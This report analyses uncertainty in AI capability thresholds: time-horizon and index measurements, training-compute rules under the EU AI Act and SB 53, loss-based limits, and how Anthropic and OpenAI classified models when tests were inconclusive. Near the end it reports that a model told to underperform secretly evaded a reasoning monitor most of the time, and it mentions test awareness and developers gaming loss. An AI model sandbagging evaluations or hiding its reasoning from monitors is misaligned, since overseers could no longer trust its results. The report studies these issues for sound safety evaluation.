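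The choice of analysis also affects the result. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in human task times might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error changed individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stability of the trend is reassuring for forecasts of progress, but a threshold decision depends on where an individual model falls.

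Equal proportional increases in task time do not mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A guard band that halves the time limit would offer little protection within the 2-to-30-minute range.

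### General indices in biology and cybersecurity

A general index is a poor substitute for a test of a specific danger, because a highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its index for cybersecurity, mathematics and software engineering, but none for biology. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI.

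The index's interval doesn't include this mismatch. Suppose a cyber threshold corresponds to 155 on the general scale, and a model scores 150 with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. If that were the only uncertainty, the model would almost certainly be below the threshold. But if models' cyber abilities typically differ from their general scores by about 5 points, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 5²), or 5.1 points, and the probability that the model is below the threshold falls to about 84%.

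Converting a score into real-world performance can introduce much larger errors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' own work is probably messier than benchmark tasks, so the two kinds of horizon may not measure the same thing, which is a good reason not to substitute one for the other in a safety policy.

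A general index is more useful for deciding which models need closer testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model is weaker across relevant benchmarks, that may be enough for it to pass. The comparison becomes less reliable as models get closer to a threshold, and the forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for further tests rather than too few.

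### When the evidence conflicts

Benchmarks are quick, but often relate only indirectly to real harm. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and can follow up anything suspicious, but the result depends on their skill and how much time they have. A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it measures more directly how much the model helps. But trials are expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect a small sample or a poor design.

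The most realistic evidence should not automatically override other evidence. Suppose a model above the example company's threshold raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 10% to 20%, while a model below it has no effect. The company starts with even odds that its model is above the threshold. The model then tests as dangerous on a benchmark, as do 95% of models above the threshold and 40% of those below. The odds that the model is above the threshold rise to 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1.

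The company next runs a trial with 50 novices in each group and finds no statistically significant difference. A trial this small would miss a true doubling about 71% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model is safe. It lowers the odds that the model is above the threshold only to about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance. With 200 novices in each group, the trial would miss the doubling about 20% of the time, and the same result would lower that chance to 33%.

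This calculation assumes that the two results are independent once the model's true ability is known, and it uses error rates that a company would often have to get from experts. Structured methods are meant to make those judgements less arbitrary. In a Delphi process, experts give estimates privately, see one another's reasons and then revise. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", organisers also ask questions to which they know the answers, and give more weight to experts whose probabilities turn out to be accurate and informative. For AI, organisers could ask experts to estimate the results of earlier trials that the experts have not seen.

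Evaluators with good access to evidence can still disagree about how to combine it. In its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. A trial with novices can reduce this uncertainty for later models if the company uses it to calibrate cheaper tests, by checking which benchmark scores go with a real increase in what novices can do.

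### Choosing the weights too late

A company that sees the scores before it chooses the weights can often get the result it wants. Suppose a model scores 62, 55, 48, 41 and 34 on five tests, and it passes if the weighted average is below 50. With equal weights, the average is 48 and the model passes. If every weight has to be between 10% and 40%, the average can still be anywhere from about 42 to 54, and the company's experts could probably make a reasonable case for the weights at either end.

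Choosing the weights after seeing the scores greatly raises the error rate. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on all five tests, each with an independent standard uncertainty of 5 points. With equal weights and a 95% guard band, it passes 5% of the time. If the company keeps the same acceptance limit but picks the most favourable weights in that range, the model passes roughly 27% of the time.

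Statistical weights like those in the ECI remove some of this freedom, but someone still chooses the benchmarks. Before testing starts, the decision rule should therefore list the tests, their weights and how missing results will be treated. If the company later finds that one test was faulty, it can publish the verdict with and without that test.

Expert judgement also needs rules set in advance. Before the trial with 50 novices, the company could write down that finding no significant difference would not be enough to overturn a worrying benchmark result. If it waits until after the trial, when a release date is approaching, the same people might find the trial much more convincing.

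## Training-compute thresholds and their measurement

Lawmakers need a way to decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. Most have chosen training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total from its training plans, without the prompts, tools and graders that make capability tests hard to interpret.

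A developer's estimate of training compute has measurement error, which is the difference between the estimate and the number of operations actually performed in training. Using compute as a proxy for capability adds proxy error, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Counting operations more carefully reduces only the measurement error.

### The rules in December 2026

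The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model can get that label for having "high-impact capabilities". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

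The provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under Article 52 of the Act, if the provider learns beforehand that the model will meet the threshold, the two weeks start then, so a provider that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have to give notice before training ends.

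Providers can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. Article 52 requires them to submit their arguments with the notification and show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria such as dataset size.

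California's SB 53 has no such procedure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so compute is the legal test itself, not just evidence of capability. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

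A much lower EU threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts based it on eight reference models that took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the threshold falls within the range of its own examples. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission's working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP a few months earlier. The proposed threshold therefore rose tenfold in a few months, and estimates of a single training run's compute rarely change that much in that time.

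### Two ways to estimate compute

The architecture method starts from the design of the model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens,

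C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 4% below the EU line.

The hardware method starts from the computers instead:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so it is usually well under 100%. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 33 days, or about 2.85 million seconds, at 35% utilisation. Then

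C ≈ 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (2.85 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Unrounded, the result is 9.98 × 10²⁴, within 4% of the other estimate and just under the 10²⁵ threshold. At 30% utilisation it would be about 8.5 × 10²⁴, and at 42% about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The estimate crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 35.1%, so a developer relying on this method alone would have to know its utilisation to within a tenth of a percentage point to tell which side it was on.

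The architecture method is less exact than it looks, because its factor of 6 leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage. For a standard design, including that work adds a fraction of about s/(6d), where s is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values representing each token inside it. With s at about 8,000 and d at about 16,000, which is typical for a model of this size, the addition is 8%. This raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

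Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. If the 400 billion in the example were an eighth of the model's full size, someone who used the full size by mistake would get 7.7 × 10²⁵, which is eight times too high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of measurement and calls for standardised methods.

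### What to count

A developer also has to decide which operations belong in the total. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training text written by another model. Writing a token takes only the two prediction operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 1 trillion tokens uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

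| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining and 1 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| Both, plus an abandoned run a tenth as large as the final one | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

The synthetic data alone takes the model over the threshold. The recitals do not mention abandoned runs. If the developer reused nothing from the run, there is a fair case for excluding its compute, since it added nothing to the final model. The case is weaker if the developer kept a partly trained version and continued training it.

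Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, a developer that distills or quantizes a model must include the original model's compute when determining whether the smaller model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. Without this rule, a developer could shrink a model and count only the small amount of compute used to shrink it.

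A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original developer's figure could be off by 30% either way, a third of the true value could be from 2.2 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines set fixed thresholds for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure.

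### The developer's error and the outsider's

Providers may use either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. WilmerHale reports this figure, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes it as a margin around the reported estimate. Under that reading, a reported total of 9.6 × 10²⁴ is acceptable if the true total is between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵.

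The 30% figure is a cap on uncertainty, like UKAS's limit for weighing vehicles, and not a guard band. If it represents two standard uncertainties, the standard uncertainty is 15% of the estimate, and the probability that the example model is below the threshold is about 61%. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure a model was below the threshold would treat any estimate above about 8.0 × 10²⁴ as a fail.

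Outside estimators such as Epoch AI usually have much less to go on, because developers keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Suppose an outsider's standard uncertainty is a factor of 1.5 for the number of chips, 1.5 for the length of the run, 1.2 for utilisation and 2 for the speed of the chips. Since the quantities multiply, the outsider combines the logarithms of these factors:

√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.92

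One standard deviation of error in an outsider's estimate of training compute is a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. To be 95% sure that a model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the outsider would need an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less.

The factor of 2 for speed is realistic. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers don't always disclose which they used. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who publishes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 8-bit format. After Anthropic indicated in December 2026 that the figure was probably under 10²⁶, Nesov wrote in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic had more likely used 16-bit numbers and about half as much hardware time. His original guess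 was therefore probably too high by a factor of at least three, which on a logarithmic scale is about four times the 30% error that the Commission tolerates.

How much these errors matter depends on how many models are near the threshold. If models' training compute were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a 30% margin of error would leave the classification of about 13% of them in doubt, and a factor of 2.5 would leave about 40% in doubt. But a developer that wants to avoid the duties can choose to stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Models may therefore cluster just below the threshold, where even a small error can change how they are classified.

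### When the count is right and the proxy is wrong

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training.

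Nesov points out that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10²⁶ FLOP. If they are, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release and reporting critical safety incidents, apply to individual frontier models, so they would not cover a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in at a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

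This happens because developers have learned to get more from each operation, not because of measurement error, since a perfect count would give the same result. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms now contribute so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. At that rate, a fixed compute threshold would drift by 30%, the Commission's whole margin for measurement error, in about three months. If the error from using compute as a proxy for capability is a factor of 3 and the measurement error is 15%, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.03. Eliminating the measurement error would reduce that only to 3.

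Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The change would match the EU's threshold, but if efficiency keeps tripling every year, it would offset only about two years of progress.

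A limit on single runs also doesn't cover most of a company's computing. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At $2 per chip-hour, with the chips and 35% utilisation from the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. The quarter's spending would have paid for about 60 such runs, although much of it presumably went on serving customers and on experiments.

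The frontier could instead be defined by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with improvements in algorithms, but it brings back all the difficulties of testing. In November 2026, a state report in California recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), so the state may come to depend less on any such threshold.

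### Limits based on pretraining loss

The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed use a different proxy, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by this measure of how badly they predict unseen text:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token)

where P(token) is the probability the model gave to each of the n tokens that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41% on (geometric) average. Perplexity is e^L, so it ranks models in the same order.

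Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers add parameters, data and compute. Loss also falls when developers find a better algorithm, but a FLOP count would not reflect that improvement. Pachocki proposes that developers cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Loss has advantages as a measurement. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that it summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Its random error can also be very small. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, averaging over 10 million independent tokens gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.0005.

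The proxy error is much larger. Kaplan's reply, published on 4 December, compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the further gain to o3 also came from reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

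The relationship also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Lowering loss by 0.03 would have taken a developer 16 months at the old rate but takes about ten weeks at the new one, so a developer could reach a limit that seemed far off within a quarter.

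Kaplan also worries that developers could game pretraining loss. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to weaken the product or lie about the results.

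Another objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier. In an automated audit of four Claude models with similar training after pretraining, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A compute count or an index score might not reveal this.

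Both sides seem to accept that loss is informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several tracking measures, and Kaplan would keep it as an early warning, together with an index score taken after training. With limits at a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 140, GPT-4.5 would fail on loss, o1 and o3 would fail on the index, and only GPT-4o would pass both.

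Developers would need a common scale before they could share a limit on loss. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from its own codebase, which other companies cannot use. A common scale would require a set of texts that every developer's models could be scored on and none had been trained on, probably kept secret by an outside body.

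## How AI developers decide when tests are inconclusive

When developers want to release a model, they usually have a mix of test results, some worrying and some not, rather than one score to compare with one limit. Anthropic and OpenAI handle this in roughly the same way. Testers start with tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability. If the model does too well on those, they run harder tests and consult experts inside and outside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

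A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should be easier than the capability itself. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and has to predict the rest. Designing a new pathogen is much more open-ended, so OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly even on this test may have little ability to design one. But a low score doesn't always show a lack of ability. On an older protein test that OpenAI is retiring, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%, though the newer model probably didn't know less about proteins.

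### "Cannot rule out"

When rule-out tests are inconclusive, both companies have often treated a model as over the threshold without concluding that it was. They call this precautionary, but it is in effect guarded acceptance without a stated guard band. The example model that scored 44 has an 88% chance of being below 50. A company that requires 95% would report that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, while one that requires 80% would report that it had ruled it out. Outside readers of either report cannot tell which requirement the company used, or whether it chose one before seeing the score.

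In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections, without having determined that the model needed them. In one trial, people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of five or more a sign of significant additional risk. The model would have passed this trial under simple acceptance, where any result within the limit passes, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit.

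In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

For its biology rating of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. It based the indicative thresholds on the performance of human experts.

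| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound. This puts the model over the threshold on three tests instead of two. The company thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated. Without them, the model is over the threshold on one of the remaining two tests and under it on the other. On the published protocols, the model's adjusted score was 49 out of 108, which is 1.8 standard uncertainties below the threshold. That is just enough for a 95% guard band if sampling is the only source of error.

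OpenAI decided to "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and noted that laboratory trials might change that classification. The decision was fairly easy because the company only had to keep its existing High safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra scored below the indicative threshold for the Critical level in biology on all four current tests. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their genetic material. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, and the threshold was 0.600. With 1,100 sequences, the sampling uncertainty is about 0.023, so the gap is about three standard uncertainties.

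The threshold itself is much less certain. OpenAI calls its thresholds for these tests preliminary, and based the other three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If OpenAI had set the virus-shell test's threshold at 0.5, the model would have exceeded it.

### Asking the staff

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding.

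Staff opinions are useful because staff use the model on the actual work, which benchmarks only imitate. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of the staff disagreeing. A larger survey would help less than if the answers were independent, because colleagues share tools, an employer and ideas about what it means to replace someone, and so may make the same mistakes. They may also have a financial interest in the answer. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

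Anthropic could make such surveys more informative by asking staff to predict whether the model would complete particular week-long projects, then having the model attempt some of them to learn whose judgement to trust.

Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, and the closest thing to a margin was the unanimous survey. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable model. Such a report was the main thing that crossing the threshold would have required, so Anthropic could meet most of the requirements without being certain whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

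In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for Opus 5. These views are compatible because a method can give the right answer for one model and still be too weak to detect a more capable one.

### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, because it could not functionally replace the rare experts a new weapon would require. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Fable 5.1 is the same model with tighter safeguards for general use. Anthropic released it with the biological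 safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Uncertainty was a reason to fail Claude Opus 4 but not Mythos 5.1, so the rule for CB-2 seems closer to simple acceptance. Anthropic may also have been much surer about Mythos 5.1, since "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had made similar comparisons for Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July.

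When testers compare a new model with an older one using the same tasks and scaffold, much of the bias affects both scores, so the difference between the models is more certain than either score. But any error in the verdict on the older model carries over to the new one, and small differences add up over successive comparisons.

Suppose the example company compares each new model only with the one before. The first model scored 44, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, and each successor appears to score 2 points higher than the last, with an uncertainty of 2 points in the difference. The probability of being below the threshold falls from 88% for the first model to 77% for the second and 64% for the third. Each step looks small, but the company would miss the overall decline if it carried the first verdict forward. Stating a probability with each verdict would make the decline visible.

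Anthropic also judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its research staff and that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It described outside testing as consistent with these judgments. METR (2026) did some of that testing, with five tasks and 10 business days of access to the model, but did not intend it to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The agreement is useful evidence about the model's abilities but weaker support for the classification.

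### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that family of models High in cybersecurity, but not Critical, because they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

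The best evidence came from tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, though the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, using previously unknown flaws.

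Irregular's results were more mixed. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems but gives no number, so nobody can calculate a margin. One browser and one operating system are arguably not many. The company gave more weight to the successes than to the failures, which is reasonable because a success is stronger evidence.

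OpenAI clearly applied guarded acceptance in August, and the resulting classification contributed to training delays. The company did not restart one large training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones in September. Some of this delay was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which involved other OpenAI models.

### A stricter rule for biology than for self-improvement

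OpenAI used a more lenient rule for AI self-improvement in the same system card. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to diagnose 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It diagnosed 32 of them (78.05%), which was below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not High in AI self-improvement.

With only 41 tasks, the standard uncertainty is about 6.5 points. With a 95% guard band, the model would have passed only if the threshold was at least 89%. If the threshold was lower, the model passed only because OpenAI compared the score directly with the threshold, without the caution it had applied in biology.

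A low score is also evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model tried. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. The result shows that the model can hide underperformance when told to, but doesn't show that it tends to do so without instruction. It is still another reason to want a margin.

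Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, was rated below High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results are meant to count towards the rating.

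In the decision as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI "determined" that Astra met the threshold and that Sol did not, but gave no margin for either. The two models share much of their testing error, so OpenAI could be confident that Astra was more capable at research and still be unsure that the threshold fell between them. A precautionary rule would have put Sol at High as well, unless its results were clearly lower. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High "rather than dodging", but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

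### Early-warning levels

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. The company sets a lower alert threshold for its early-warning tests to give itself time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections.

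An alert level has to allow for growth in ability as well as measurement error. If scores rise by g points a month, the company tests every t₁ months, and safeguards take t₂ months to prepare, the alert level is

W = T − g × (t₁ + t₂) − 1.645u

Suppose the example company's models improve by 1 point a month, it tests every three months, and it needs four months to build safeguards. With a threshold of 50 and a u of 5, the alert level is 50 − 7 − 8.2, or about 35. If models improve twice as fast, the alert level drops to about 28. Since developers are often wrong about the rate of progress, they should probably base the alert level on a high estimate of that rate.

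A company that sets the alert level too low will get an alert for almost every model, and its staff may stop taking alerts seriously. But a false alarm leads only to more testing and earlier preparation, so it is much less serious than a false fail at the threshold itself.

OpenAI has had much less than four months' warning. It announced its preparations for High biology models in June 2025 and classified ChatGPT agent as High in July. With GPT-6 Astra, its assessment went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. Safeguards that take four months to build would have come far too late in both cases if work had begun at the announcement.

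### Precaution when the next step is a pause

Most of the precautionary decisions so far cost relatively little because the developer had already prepared the next set of safeguards. A fail would cost more if it stopped development. If the expected cost of a false pass is $200 million, as in the earlier example, the required probability that the model is below the threshold depends on the cost of a false fail.

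| What a fail requires | Cost of a false fail | Required probability | Verdict on the model that scored 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing safeguards | $1 million | 99.5% | Fail |
| Building new safeguards | $10 million | 95.2% | Fail |
| Pausing for several months | $200 million | 50% | Pass |

In each row, the model has the same 88% chance of being below the threshold, but it passes only when a fail would be burdensome. A company that follows this rule consistently will therefore look less cautious as its safeguards become more demanding.

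But a higher threshold usually guards against greater harm. If a false pass at that threshold would cause $2 billion in harm, the model needs a 91% probability of being below the threshold to avoid a pause, and it again falls short. A developer would therefore stay about as cautious at higher thresholds if the expected harm grows about as fast as the cost of preventing it. But the developer knows what a pause would cost it and can only guess at the harm, so it may give too much weight to the cost of the pause.

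OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its work is the best evidence that a company will make a substantial sacrifice while it is still unsure. But the pause was partial and lasted only weeks. A company might be much less willing to stop for a year on the same evidence.

Developers can also reduce the burden of precaution by starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of requests blocked by the model's biology safeguards by about 85% in August 2026, but kept the blocks on higher-risk work such as virology. This option exists only when failing a test leads to adjustable safeguards, rather than to a pause on a single training run, which can't be partly lifted.

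### Policies that changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The new version, RSP 3.0, puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model, released to a limited group in April, was the first Anthropic assessed under the new version. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but it had to rely on judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

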